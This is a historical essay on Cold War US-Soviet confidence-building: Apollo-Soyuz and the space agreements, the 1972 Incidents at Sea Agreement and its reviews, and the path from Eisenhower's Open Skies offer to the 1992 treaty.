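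At the time, both countries used docking systems in which a probe on one spacecraft entered a cone-shaped socket on the other, so two craft with the same part could not dock. NASA had been developing a "neuter" unit for a future space station, and Paine invited two Soviet engineers to Houston to examine it. For the joint flight the two sides built what they called an androgynous system, with a similar guide ring on each craft. The rings latched together, and the mechanism then aligned the two craft and pulled them together until the joint was airtight. One craft still had to extend its ring to make contact, but either could do so. Neither country had to accept a permanently passive role, and in principle any craft with the system could rescue any other that had it. The equality applied only to the hardware, since the plan of April 1972 had Apollo do the manoeuvring.

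The engineers had to explain everything that crossed the boundary between the two spacecraft, but much less of what lay behind it. Each country still launched its own craft on its own rocket. When Low asked how the Soviet project fitted into the rest of the space programme, an academician "responded in some detail, but really said nothing". Soviet officials were also reluctant to publicise minor faults during the flight because they thought the public might misunderstand them. In 1974, *Aviation Week* articles based on conversations with American astronauts questioned whether Soyuz was fit to fly.

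The exchanges also gave intelligence agencies useful information. At a 1972 meeting of the working group on space medicine, Soviet participants showed great interest in American space suits and mentioned a request to buy several. The National Security Archive's *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space, Part 1* (2021) shows that the CIA took note because a Soviet Moon landing would require a similar suit.

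### The flight, the lapse and the renewal

Apollo and Soyuz docked on 17 July 1975, about 225 kilometres above the Earth. The crews visited each other for two days and carried out five joint experiments. NASA put its costs at $214 million, not counting a rocket and spacecraft worth $100 million left over from the Moon programme. Critics called the flight a "250 million dollar handshake". They argued that it had given away American technology and made the Soviet Union look like a technological equal. They also argued that the docking system was of little use because Apollo would never fly again. Supporters denied that the flight had transferred any significant technology and thought that the Soviet programme had become more open.

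The two governments renewed the agreement for five years in 1977 and planned to dock an American shuttle with a Salyut station, perhaps in 1981. By 1978 the White House doubted that another spectacular joint mission was in the American interest, and the project faded. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, the United States let the agreement expire in 1982 as part of its sanctions against the Soviet Union.

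Space cooperation shrank as relations worsened in these years, although the National Security Archive describes it as "seemingly untouched." The joint working groups had ceased to exist, and by 1985 the two countries had started no new bilateral projects. The remaining cooperation was smaller or less direct. A Soviet satellite carried four American medical devices in 1983 under plans made before the lapse. American instruments flew on Soviet probes to Venus and Halley's Comet, but American scientists had to supply them through German and Hungarian partners.

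President Reagan called for renewed cooperation in June 1984, and Congress passed a law supporting it. This time Soviet officials insisted on linkage, calling the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for missile defence, a serious obstacle to any major cooperation in space. The two governments signed a new space agreement in April 1987 even though Reagan had not given up his plan. Cooperation went much further after the Soviet Union dissolved, and in December 1993 the United States and its partners invited Russia to join their space station (Logsdon and Millar, 2001, *US-Russian Cooperation in Human Spaceflight*).

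*United States Soviet Space Cooperation* (2016) describes both governments as expanding cooperation to symbolise warmer relations and cutting it when relations worsened. The events of 1972, 1982 and 1987 fit this pattern well. The first agreement fits less well, because Keldysh and Webb confirmed it in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. It may have survived because it was too modest to be worth cancelling.

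### Weapons in orbit

In December 1961 the UN General Assembly declared that international law applied in space and that no state could claim territory there. Khrushchev raised legal questions in his letter of March 1962, but Dryden insisted that the scientists' talks stick to technical matters, so diplomats took up the legal questions at the United Nations instead.

The United States had also declared that it would not put weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and it urged other countries to adopt the same policy, according to a report on American space activities in 1962 republished by NASA (2024). In November 1962 John McCloy, an adviser to Kennedy, suggested to a Soviet envoy that they ban all military use of space, along with nuclear tests. The Soviet Union linked limits on weapons in space to the removal of American bases abroad, and its draft declaration of legal principles, submitted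 in April 1963, would have outlawed spy satellites. In June it rejected the Mexican draft treaty on nuclear weapons in space.

Moscow dropped both demands after the partial test ban treaty that August. On 17 October 1963 the General Assembly called on all states not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. On 13 December it adopted a declaration of legal principles, which made states responsible for their activities in space and liable for damage they caused. These resolutions were political commitments. The Outer Space Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 27 January 1967, turned their main provisions into binding obligations.

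The treaty gave no one the right to inspect a satellite before launch, so neither country had to open its launch sites. It also did not restrict ground-based missiles or spy satellites. For the United States, the ban on weapons in orbit confirmed an existing policy. By Downs and colleagues' measure, this was a shallow commitment, though it may have stopped either country from later deciding to put weapons in orbit.

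There is little sign that the treaty depended on the scientists' exchange. The Soviet Union accepted the October resolution while Blagonravov was leaving Dryden's letter unanswered, and it signed the treaty when there was very little bilateral cooperation. Webb thought in 1964 that the Soviet willingness to agree on legal principles and the 1962 exchange might both be signs of a softer line. But he added that legal agreements required far less of the two countries than a joint Moon programme would.

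The Outer Space Treaty did little to bring about the joint flight. The 1972 cooperation agreement cited it, along with a 1968 agreement on rescuing astronauts, so the engineers worked within existing rules. But the treaty had been in force for three years before the docking talks began, and the earlier data exchange had started without it. Both kinds of agreement depended more on relations between the governments than on each other. The treaty was better able to survive a quarrel because it had no expiry date, and it stayed in force throughout the 1980s. The cooperation agreement ran for five years at a time, so the United States could end it in 1982 by letting it lapse.

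## The Incidents at Sea Agreement

On 25 May 1972, the day after Nixon and Kosygin signed the space agreement, the US secretary of the navy and the commander of the Soviet fleet signed a set of rules for ships and aircraft that met on the high seas. The United States had asked for talks on the subject in the spring of 1968, and the Soviet Union agreed to hold them about 31 months later. The two delegations settled most of the American agenda in the first round, partly because the Soviet side left its own main concern for the second.

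### Collisions in the Sea of Japan

For the first 15 years after the Second World War, most dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces were in the air, near Soviet territory. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) cites one account that these encounters killed more than 200 American airmen. The Soviet navy was mainly a coastal force in those years, but in the 1960s it began to operate on every ocean, and its ships met American ones far more often.

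The historian David Winkler describes these encounters in a paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). Soviet crews aimed weapons at American carrier groups, fired flares, blinded sailors with searchlights and cut across the paths of ships that were launching aircraft or taking on supplies. American officers took part too. Elmo Zumwalt, who later led the US Navy, played "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken" with a Soviet frigate in the Baltic in 1962. He admitted that both sides played, although official American statements always blamed the Russians. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet Navy, complained about American jets flying low over Soviet cargo ships.

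On 10 May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker, which was hunting submarines in the Sea of Japan, collided with a Soviet destroyer. The next day a second Soviet destroyer ran into the Walker. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, suggested that the government consider letting the Navy open fire in such cases. President Johnson preferred to talk, and in 1968 the United States proposed discussions on "Safety on the Sea". Winkler dates the proposal to 16 April, although the Federation of American Scientists dates it to March.

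Moscow did not take up the offer, even after one of its bombers crashed into the Norwegian Sea that May while making low passes near the carrier USS Essex, killing everyone on the plane. Yet incidents at sea fell markedly from late 1968 and stayed down through 1969. Redden and Saunders think American expressions of concern were one of several reasons. The improvement ended in 1970, when the Soviet navy held Okean 70, an exercise with more than 200 ships, and both sides went back to harassing each other.

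### Why Moscow changed its mind

On 10 November 1970 Georgi Korniyenko of the Soviet foreign ministry met Boris Klosson, the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow. He told Klosson that the "competent organs" were now ready to accept the American proposal, and suggested meeting in Moscow early in 1971.

Klosson had two guesses about the reason. In October a small plane carrying an American general, Edward Scherrer, had strayed from Turkey in bad weather and landed in Soviet Armenia. The Soviet government held the passengers for almost three weeks and released them on the day Korniyenko gave his answer. Klosson thought Moscow might want a friendly gesture involving the military to make up for the affair. His other guess was that the Soviet leadership was alarmed because a Soviet destroyer had collided with the British carrier Ark Royal the previous evening, killing Soviet sailors.

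Winkler dismisses the Ark Royal theory because no bureaucracy reacts overnight. He accepts that the Scherrer affair may have provided the occasion but looks for the motive in the Soviet navy's situation.

Part of his evidence comes from a reception in Leningrad in October 1971, during the first round of talks. Captain Robert Congdon of the American delegation tried to talk to a Soviet commander in his early thirties whose hands were shaking with nerves. A senior Soviet captain took Congdon aside and told him that the Soviet navy had grown too fast. It had given its new missile ships to young officers trained on the weapons, instead of retraining older men from the coastal fleet. Some of the young captains lacked the maturity or skill to handle a ship near the Americans, so the navy wanted some controls.

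This is the most direct Soviet statement of a motive, but Congdon paraphrased it from memory two decades later. The captain was also talking to a member of the opposing delegation, and his story supported the Soviet delegation's request for fixed minimum distances between ships.

Winkler's other explanations mostly concern what the Soviet Union stood to gain. Its merchant fleet had grown from two million tons of cargo capacity after the war to more than thirteen million by about 1970, and its navy could not protect those ships around the world. The navy also ranked low among the Soviet armed services, and a formal relationship with the US Navy would give it something no other service had. Steve Kime, a retired American naval attaché, told Winkler that an agreement would make the Soviet navy look like the equal of the American one, which it was not. Finally, neither government wanted to lose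 ships or start a war because of a captain's mistake.

Redden and Saunders consider this last motive the most important. A collision at sea could draw in other ships nearby before anyone in Moscow or Washington knew about it, whereas a clash between aircraft usually involved only a few planes under the constant direction of ground controllers, who had time to think. Redden and Saunders also cite détente and the growth of Soviet surveillance. Soviet ships and aircraft had begun to spy on American forces much as the Americans spied on them, so both sides had something to lose from harassment. They concede that they have too little information to weigh the three causes precisely.

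Most of these motives already existed in 1968, so they do less to explain why Moscow agreed to talks in November 1970 than why it might want an agreement at all. Détente fits the timing best, since the two governments had begun talks on limiting strategic weapons a year earlier. Okean 70 may also have shown Soviet admirals how crowded the sea could become. The American proposal of 1968 created none of these conditions, but it allowed Moscow to accept talks without having to ask for them.

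### One round for the American agenda

The first round began 11 months after Korniyenko's answer, and Washington's preparations took up much of that time. In February, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971) ordered a study of the military and intelligence issues and how they related to maritime law, allied interests and relations with Moscow. The Nixon administration issued instructions in May, and the delegation flew to Moscow in October.

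John Warner, the under secretary of the navy, led the American delegation. The Soviet hosts drove the Americans from the airport in limousines and assured them that this would be a navy-run affair, without the usual obstacles for foreign visitors. This was an advantage, because the navies could give orders to the captains whose behaviour they were discussing. The space scientists of 1962 had lacked such authority, and Blagonravov had promised data on behalf of a programme that he did not run.

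The two chairmen ended the talks by signing an *ad referendum* understanding. In *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, Sonnenfeldt (1971), a member of Henry Kissinger's staff, enclosed a draft memorandum for Kissinger to send to Nixon, reporting that the text covered all the major American objectives. Warner partly credited the Soviet side's willingness to put off issues he had no authority to discuss, mostly encounters between the two sides' aircraft.

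The Soviet delegation had not given up on those issues. Warner expected Moscow to withhold final approval until it had seen the results of at least two rounds. He thought it would want to discuss its main concerns in the second round and would expect the Americans to go further than his instructions had allowed. Because the text was *ad referendum*, the Soviet side could accept nearly everything the Americans wanted and still back out if it got nothing in return.

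Washington noticed that this gave Moscow some leverage. A week later Kissinger (1971), in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, asked officials to weigh the pros and cons of finalising the agreed points before a second round. That would have secured the American gains first, but it would also have meant asking the Soviet Union to approve them while its own concerns were unanswered. He also requested a study of how American military aircraft behaved near Soviet aircraft and ships, and of the legal forms an agreement might take, from an understanding between the two navies to one between the governments. The delegations had therefore agreed on much of the substance before Washington had decided whether the result should bind the state.

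The two governments met again in Washington in May 1972, days before Nixon left for the Moscow summit, and produced a single intergovernmental agreement instead of finalising the first part separately. Warner, by then secretary of the navy, and Gorshkov signed it on 25 May, and it entered into force at once. The summit gave both sides a deadline, although the agreement got little attention there compared with the first limits on strategic weapons.

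Under the finished text, pilots must take care near the other side's aircraft as well as its ships, so the Soviet side seems to have got part of what it had waited for. The two sides signed the agreement just over four years after the American proposal. Korniyenko replied after about 31 months, and the first round of talks began 11 months later, but the signing came only seven months after that.

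### No fixed distances

The main dispute in Moscow was over how close one side's ships and aircraft could come to the other's. The Soviet delegation wanted the agreement to state minimum distances. The Americans refused, for two reasons that Winkler reports.

The United States had two reasons to oppose a fixed minimum distance between ships. The first was intelligence. Each navy learned about the other by getting close to its ships, and American naval intelligence argued that a minimum distance would hurt the United States more. American warships made hundreds of visits to foreign ports, where they let the public on board, while Soviet ships were much harder to see up close. The second reason was legal. Governments were negotiating over the law of the sea at the time, and American officials feared that fixed distances would set a dangerous precedent. They were presumably concerned that closing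 the water around a ship to other ships would limit the freedom to sail anywhere on the high seas, on which the US Navy relied.

The Soviet side gave way, on the understanding that the two navies could come back to the subject, as a historian of détente, Richard Moss, explains in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. The agreement instead sets general standards of conduct and bans some specific kinds of harassment. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, and the Federation of American Scientists list its main rules:

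- Captains must follow the international regulations for preventing collisions, in letter and spirit. Near the other side's ships they must stay "well clear" and not hinder a formation's manoeuvres.
- A ship that is watching another must keep far enough away to avoid "embarrassing or endangering" it.
- Ships must not get in the way of vessels that are launching aircraft, recovering them or taking on supplies at sea.
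- Crews must not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges.
- Pilots must use the greatest caution when they approach the other side's aircraft or ships. They must not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.
- Ships must use agreed signals when they manoeuvre within sight of each other, and must signal when submarines are exercising nearby.
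- Each side should give notice, as a rule three to five days ahead, of anything it plans to do that could endanger ships or aircraft.

Both sides could therefore go on spying, as long as they did it safely. The rules also needed no inspectors, because a crew whose ship is nearly hit is well placed to see the violation. This avoided the conflict between inspection and secrecy that had defeated the 1958 surprise attack conference.

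General standards are harder to apply than a fixed distance, though. A captain can measure 500 metres on a radar screen, but two captains may disagree in good faith about what counts as "well clear". A fixed distance would have been easier for the inexperienced officers whom the Soviet captain described to Congdon. Soviet delegates proposed one again at later meetings, and the Americans rejected it each time. Some of those Americans later told Winkler that the proposal had probably been benign and had addressed a real concern.

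### Lost luggage and the first review

The agreement gave the two navies two ways to deal with complaints. They could pass information about an incident through the naval attachés at their embassies, without waiting for diplomats to exchange formal protests. They would also meet once a year to review how the rules were working, with the two countries taking turns as host.

Vice Admiral John Weinel led the American side at the first review, which opened in Washington on 14 May 1973. He told his officers not to boast or look for secrets, and to admit to themselves that the Russians might sometimes be right. According to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie*, an airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, and its head, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, came down to breakfast in the previous day's clothes and demanded to know where his luggage was. For reasons he could never explain, Weinel replied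 that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev ordered ham and eggs, and for the rest of his stay he told people what an honest man Weinel was.

The review also led the two governments to sign a protocol on 22 May, less than a year after the original agreement. Each promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships. This addressed the safety of the merchant fleet, one of the Soviet concerns that Winkler identifies. The two navies had found the gap themselves by discussing how the rules worked in practice.

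Later reviews dealt with air encounters, which the first negotiators had put off. In 1983 John Lehman, President Reagan's secretary of the navy, said that when Soviet harassment formed a pattern, the Americans would raise it at the next meeting, "and those practices stopped". He added that the Soviet side had complained about how American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers, and that the US Navy had changed its procedures. These changes were made without amending the agreement. The two navies could discuss which approaches had been too close even though they never agreed on a minimum distance.

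Captain Edward Melanson, who served on several American delegations to the meetings, thought the Americans saw the agreement as technical, while the Soviet navy saw it as political and valued it for setting the navy apart from the other Soviet services. Soviet delegations kept the same members from year to year and were willing to admit when their ships had broken the rules. If Melanson is right, the Soviet navy had its own reasons to maintain the agreement, regardless of relations between the governments.

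### From the October War to the Korean airliner

The agreement had been in force for less than 17 months when it faced its first serious test, the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. The United States and the Soviet Union together sent nearly 150 warships to the eastern Mediterranean. Pedrozo reports that the two navies had no serious incidents there and gives the agreement part of the credit.

A harder test of the agreement followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the US Navy sent the landing ship USS Harlan County to the Barents Sea to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises. By the American count, Soviet ships and aircraft broke the agreement's rules six times between 11 and 18 April, and two more incidents followed that month. American officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. The next review of the agreement was due to open in Moscow on 12 May, and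 the head of the US Navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, thought about postponing it. Defense Department officials had already considered delaying the review or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna because of the invasion.

A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponing the review. He warned that the Soviet Union might claim that the United States had broken the agreement and that the two sides would have to renegotiate it. He also argued that it made little sense to cancel the review because of violations, since the review was the place to complain about them. His argument prevailed, and the delegation went to Moscow to discuss the *Harlan County*, according to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*.

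The Americans showed their displeasure in the social programme instead. They declined lavish entertainment outside Moscow, which annoyed their hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Soviet officers visiting in 1979 had toured New York and Newport, but in 1981 the Americans took them to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. The meetings stayed cordial, even as the Reagan administration let the space cooperation agreement lapse in 1982. The naval reviews were harder to give up because the US Navy had a practical use for them every year.

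On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, west of the island of Sakhalin. Soviet ships then tried to interfere with the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the channel the agreement provided. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, summed up the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said that the Soviet ships stopped.

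At the next review, in May 1984, the Soviet officers discussed their conduct openly. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, an American delegate, said the Soviets did everything possible to restore confidence. This account is American, but it describes a Soviet concession at one of the worst moments of the decade. By then the agreement provided the only direct contact between the two countries' armed forces, and officers also used the meetings to raise other matters, according to the abstract of Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*.

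The agreement did not prevent the collisions of February 1988, when two Soviet warships deliberately rammed two American warships that had entered Soviet-claimed waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of innocent passage. The 1972 rules covered how captains should behave when they met on the high seas, but not where a ship was entitled to be. The two governments had to negotiate a separate statement on innocent passage to deal with that. A similar dispute over coastal waters later hampered the US–China maritime agreement of 1998.

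### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement taking effect. He takes these figures from an article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. They warrant some caution, because Pedrozo also cites the article for the Walker collisions, which he dates to 1968, a year too late.

Counts also depend on what qualifies as an incident. Winkler's book on the subject lists some 250 adversarial encounters from 1945 to 2016, according to Bogart's review, *Incidents at Sea*. At McVadon's rate of 100 a year, the two navies would have reached that total in two and a half years. Winkler must have listed only the more serious or better-documented cases, while McVadon's figure includes many smaller ones.

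Winkler finds that incidents dropped substantially in the agreement's first decade, and Lehman said in 1985 that their frequency was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. The decline was probably real, but it is harder to say how much of it the agreement caused.

Incidents had already fallen once without any agreement, in late 1968 and 1969, before rising again. A comparison that starts from a bad year such as 1970 would therefore show some improvement even if the agreement had done nothing. The Vietnam War had also brought the two navies together in Asian waters, and American forces withdrew from Vietnam in 1973, within the two years that the count covers. Relations between the governments were at their best in the same period, and the young Soviet captains were gaining experience. Any of these factors could have lowered the figure from 100.

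The period after 1979 suggests that détente was not the only reason harassment had declined. Relations had collapsed, and American policy was bringing the two navies into closer contact. There were new incidents, including those around the Harlan County, but *Cold War at sea* concludes that with small exceptions the two forces remained correct and professional. Lehman's favourable remarks also date from these years, when he served a president who was generally suspicious of agreements with Moscow.

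The agreement therefore likely had an effect of its own, mostly through the reviews and the attachés. Détente probably helped the two sides to sign it and may account for much of the early drop in incidents, but the agreement better explains why they did not return to their behaviour of the 1960s. However, the evidence for the 1980s is mainly the judgement of American officers and officials who took part, and they had reason to think well of their own work.

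Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, takes a less favourable view. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, he argues from American records that each government cared more about reducing incidents in a way that suited its other strategic and tactical aims than about cooperating against a shared danger. In his view, the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation" without easing the tension between the two countries.

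According to the negotiating record, the United States rejected fixed minimum distances between the two sides' ships and aircraft partly to protect its spying, and the White House told officials to examine intelligence interests before each round. After the agreement, the two fleets went on following each other and preparing for war. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the agreement did not affect the size or weapons of either navy.

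But "merely" understates the change. A destroyer that shadows a carrier from a safe distance is still confronting it, but is less likely to hit it and kill someone. That was worthwhile even if neither government came to trust the other more. Zhang's argument is stronger against the hope that such rules lead to limits on weapons. The two governments signed their first strategic arms agreements the day after this one, after separate talks that had begun in 1969, so the naval agreement can hardly have led to them.

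### The reviews since the Cold War

Other governments copied the agreement. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such an agreement with Moscow. Proposals for AI have since used the idea.

Russia inherited the original agreement, which has not prevented all dangerous flying. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic. That year the chairman of the defence committee in Russia's parliament, a former commander of the Black Sea Fleet, complained that the agreement still specified no minimum distances. Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, thought the Americans should reconsider their opposition to setting them. Modern sensors let ships and aircraft watch each other from further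 away, which weakens the old intelligence argument against minimum distances, and radar and satellite navigation make distances easy to measure.

The reviews have not been annual, and Moss mentions breaks of several years. But the two navies met in Rhode Island in July 2017, three years after Russia's annexation of Crimea had led Congress to restrict military cooperation. They met in Washington in July 2019, skipped 2020 because of the pandemic and met in Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine nine months later. In 2022 Winkler expected no celebration of the agreement's fiftieth anniversary, though he argued that it was designed for such a time. It is unclear whether the two navies have held a review since the invasion.

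## Open Skies, from the 1955 proposal to the 1992 treaty and its collapse

The American and Soviet navies could watch each other on the high seas without permission, but photographing the other country's interior from an aircraft required its government's consent. In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the two governments allow each other such flights, and the Soviet Union refused. By the time 25 governments signed an Open Skies treaty in 1992, satellites had been photographing both countries for decades and the Soviet Union had dissolved. Flights under the treaty continued until the United States left in 2020 and Russia followed a year later.

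### A complete blueprint at the first step

Eisenhower proposed Open Skies in Geneva on 21 July 1955, at a meeting with the Soviet, British and French leaders. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, he suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments, from beginning to end". Each would then let the other photograph its territory from the air and take the pictures home to study. He wanted to start very quickly, and called the proposal "but a beginning".

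A panel of experts meeting at Quantico, Virginia, had suggested the idea in June. Eisenhower's advisers recommended it two days before the speech and kept it secret from the British, the French and most of the American delegation. Dunay's *Open Skies*, written partly by participants in the treaty negotiations, finds no record of any major preparation. Eisenhower did not say how many flights there would be, what aircraft they would use or how much detail the cameras could record.

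The United States would also have gained much more from the flights, because the Soviet Union was a closed society. The arms control specialist Allan Krass argued that the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces in 1955, but lacked accurate information on where to aim them. Aerial photographs would have supplied that information. Dunay doubts that any American politician was planning such an attack, but Soviet leaders could not be sure of that, and they could not have taken the photographs back if relations had worsened.

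Khrushchev called the plan espionage. Premier Nikolai Bulganin was milder, telling the Soviet parliament on 4 August that both countries were large enough to hide whatever they liked and that the plan left out forces stationed abroad. In October the United States offered to extend the flights to countries where it had bases, but the Soviet Union still refused, so the omission was probably not its main objection. *Peter Jones's "Open Skies"* (Jones 2014), a short essay on his history of the treaty, attributes the refusal largely to fear, though it looked like evidence of bad intentions. Soviet leaders may have feared that the photographs would show how far behind their forces were.

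Eisenhower may not have expected the Soviets to accept. The historian John Lewis Gaddis considers Eisenhower's worry about surprise attack genuine, but also sees the offer as part of a campaign to discredit Soviet peace proposals. Krass thought the Americans knew that Moscow would say no. Eisenhower had also approved the U-2 spy plane, which would photograph the Soviet Union without its consent, so he would lose little if Moscow refused.

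On the same afternoon, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, proposed a smaller first step, in which the two sides would jointly inspect the forces within a fixed distance of the line dividing Europe. Soviet delegates suggested something similar at the Surprise Attack Conference in 1958, but by then the Americans thought it inadequate. A zone that revealed little enough for Moscow to accept would have left out the long-range weapons that most worried Washington.

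### What had changed by 1989

From the 1960s, satellites gave both superpowers much of the information that Eisenhower had wanted to collect from aircraft, so a government that agreed to overflights gave away less than it would have in 1955. The Soviet Union also dropped its objection to inspectors. At the 1984–86 Stockholm conference on military confidence-building, its delegates dismissed aerial inspection as legalised spying until 20 days before the end. Then Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, arrived and accepted inspection from the air and on the ground. Dunay attributes the change to Gorbachev's growing control over policy, since Akhromeyev turned out to have been firmly against it.

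These changes made Open Skies easier to accept but less useful. Satellites could already photograph much of what the aircraft would, and inspectors on the ground could see more.

President George H. W. Bush revived the plan in a speech in Texas on 12 May 1989. His staff had been reviewing old and new arms control ideas, and at first considered only flights between the two superpowers. Canadian Prime Minister Brian Mulroney urged Bush to include the superpowers' allies, most of which had no satellites. Bush presented the plan as a test of Gorbachev's promises of openness, saying that Soviet willingness to accept it "would reveal their commitment to change".

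The plan tested the United States too, because no arms control agreement had ever opened the country's whole mainland to foreign aircraft. American defence and intelligence officials concluded that they could tolerate one Warsaw Pact flight a week if they had enough notice. The NATO allies, who had not heard about the plan before the speech, promised only to study it carefully. According to *Canada's Role in German Unification*, an insider's account in Policy Magazine, Soviet officials were the most sceptical and wondered why Canadians were explaining an American proposal to them. The Canadians answered their questions, and by late summer the American and Soviet foreign ministers, James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze, had agreed to attend a conference.

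### A successful flight and two failed conferences

Canada and Hungary tested the idea before the talks began. On 6 January 1990, a Canadian C-130 transport plane flew over Hungary, then still a member of the Warsaw Pact. The Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies* (2010) says this flight and later trials showed that the concept was workable.

After the flight, ministers and diplomats from 23 countries met in Ottawa from 12 to 28 February, but they still disagreed on every major issue. Of their four expert groups, only the one on legal matters made progress, on fairly simple points such as which language versions would be authentic. The Soviet delegation had spent a month agreeing on a common position with its allies, but returned to its own demands once it had presented that position. A second conference, in Budapest from 23 April to 10 May, made little more progress, although foreign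 ministers had kept the next two days free for a signing ceremony.

The main disputes were over where the aircraft could fly, what they could carry, who would supply them and who would see the pictures. The Soviet delegates wanted to close some areas for national security. They also feared that Western aircraft would carry hidden sensors, and wanted each country to provide the aircraft for flights over its own territory. Baker and Shevardnadze worked out a trade in Irkutsk later in 1990. The Soviet Union would open its whole territory, and in return any country could insist that flights over its territory use its own aircraft.

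The trade did not end the deadlock, but another agreement soon gave governments more reason to want the flights. In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and other conventional weapons in Europe. Before signing, the Soviet Union had moved about 57,300 of these weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty's inspectors could not go. Open Skies flights could look for them if the aircraft had access to all of Siberia.

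### Two neighbours go first

Hungary and Romania negotiated their own Open Skies agreement before the superpowers reached one. They were formally allies, but relations were strained over the Hungarian minority in Romania, and the end of the Warsaw Pact threatened to strain them further. Their negotiators worked from the unfinished text of the Budapest conference. They agreed on the main part in three days in February 1991 and on the annexes in two and a half days in March. The two governments signed the agreement on 11 May.

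Each country could make four flights a year over the other, lasting up to three hours or covering up to 1,200 kilometres. The rules were simple, partly because neither side had advanced equipment. They allowed only photographic and video cameras and set no limit on resolution. The observing country could choose whose aircraft to use. A double camera produced two identical negatives, one for each government.

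On 29 June a Romanian An-30 made a demonstration flight while observers from the multilateral talks followed in another plane. Over Hungary it flew at 1,500 metres, and its pictures showed details 10 to 15 centimetres across. Over Romania it was raining, and the crew had to descend to 200 to 250 metres to get below the cloud. The navigation equipment was so poor that they passed over some sites three or four times, which the agreement would have prohibited on a real flight. The two countries had made more than 30 flights by the end of 1998, and Hungary spent about 5,000 euros on each of its flights.

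The chief Hungarian negotiator, Márton Krasznai, co-wrote Dunay's book, which credits the agreement with helping to restart the larger talks. The agreement probably gave the other delegations useful experience, but the Soviet Union resumed serious negotiations only after hardliners failed to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991. According to Jones, the Soviet military had been holding out, and Moscow responded favourably once opponents of Open Skies had lost their posts. Bush had already made American intelligence officials stop seeking a one-sided advantage.

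Negotiators met in Vienna that autumn and drafted about a third of the text by Christmas. When the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia took its place, and Belarus and Ukraine joined the talks in January. Ministers signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992.

Eisenhower's offer gave the treaty its idea and its name, but there is little sign that it prepared the Soviet Union to agree. Satellites, Gorbachev's policies and the failed coup had more to do with the agreement, so the 37 years between the offer and the treaty are not evidence that trust grew gradually.

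### The terms of 1992

The treaty combined broad access with tight limits on equipment and the number of flights.

| Question | Initial Western position | Initial Soviet position | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | All of each member's territory | Some areas closed for national security, but foreign bases in non-member countries included | All of each member's territory, with restrictions only for flight safety and near the borders of non-members |
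| Sensors | Any type that the host could inspect | Cameras, and radar with a resolution of 10 metres | Four types, all commercially available to every member |
| Aircraft | Supplied by the country making the flight | Supplied by the country under observation | The country under observation may insist on supplying one with a full set of sensors |
| Images | Some reluctance to share them | Equal access for all | Any member can buy a copy |

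Jones (2021), in *Making a Better Treaty on Open Skies*, credits a Czech ambassador with the idea of limiting sensors to types that everyone could buy. This limit kept the Soviet Union from falling behind because of poorer technology. The delegates then agreed that the flights should be able to tell a tank from a truck at any hour and in any weather. They settled on photographic and video cameras with a resolution of 30 centimetres, infrared scanners at 50 centimetres, and radar at 3 metres. Radar works through cloud and at night, but at 3 metres it cannot reliably pick out single vehicles.

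After the signing, the commission that ran the treaty still had to negotiate what "30 centimetres" meant. Resolution is usually the distance from the start of one black bar on a test target to the start of the next, but the commission decided to measure the width of a single bar instead. By the usual measure, this limited cameras to a resolution of about 60 centimetres. Analysts could still distinguish a tank from a truck, but many participants had expected better pictures.

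A camera records finer detail the lower it flies, so each one needed a minimum altitude. Crews flew it over a painted target at least five times, and analysts found the narrowest bars they could tell apart in the pictures. Leaving out a correction for contrast, the minimum was the average of

*H* × 30/*L*,

where *H* is the aircraft's altitude on each pass and *L* is the width of those bars in centimetres. A camera that could show 25-centimetre bars from 1,000 metres would have to stay above 1,200 metres.

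Each country also had a passive quota, the number of flights it had to accept in a year. The quota was 42 for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus together. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey, Ukraine and Britain had quotas of 12 each, and Portugal had a quota of two. A country could normally make as many flights as it had to accept, but almost everyone wanted to fly over Russia and Ukraine. At first, members had to accept only three quarters of their quotas, which came to 31 flights for Russia and Belarus.

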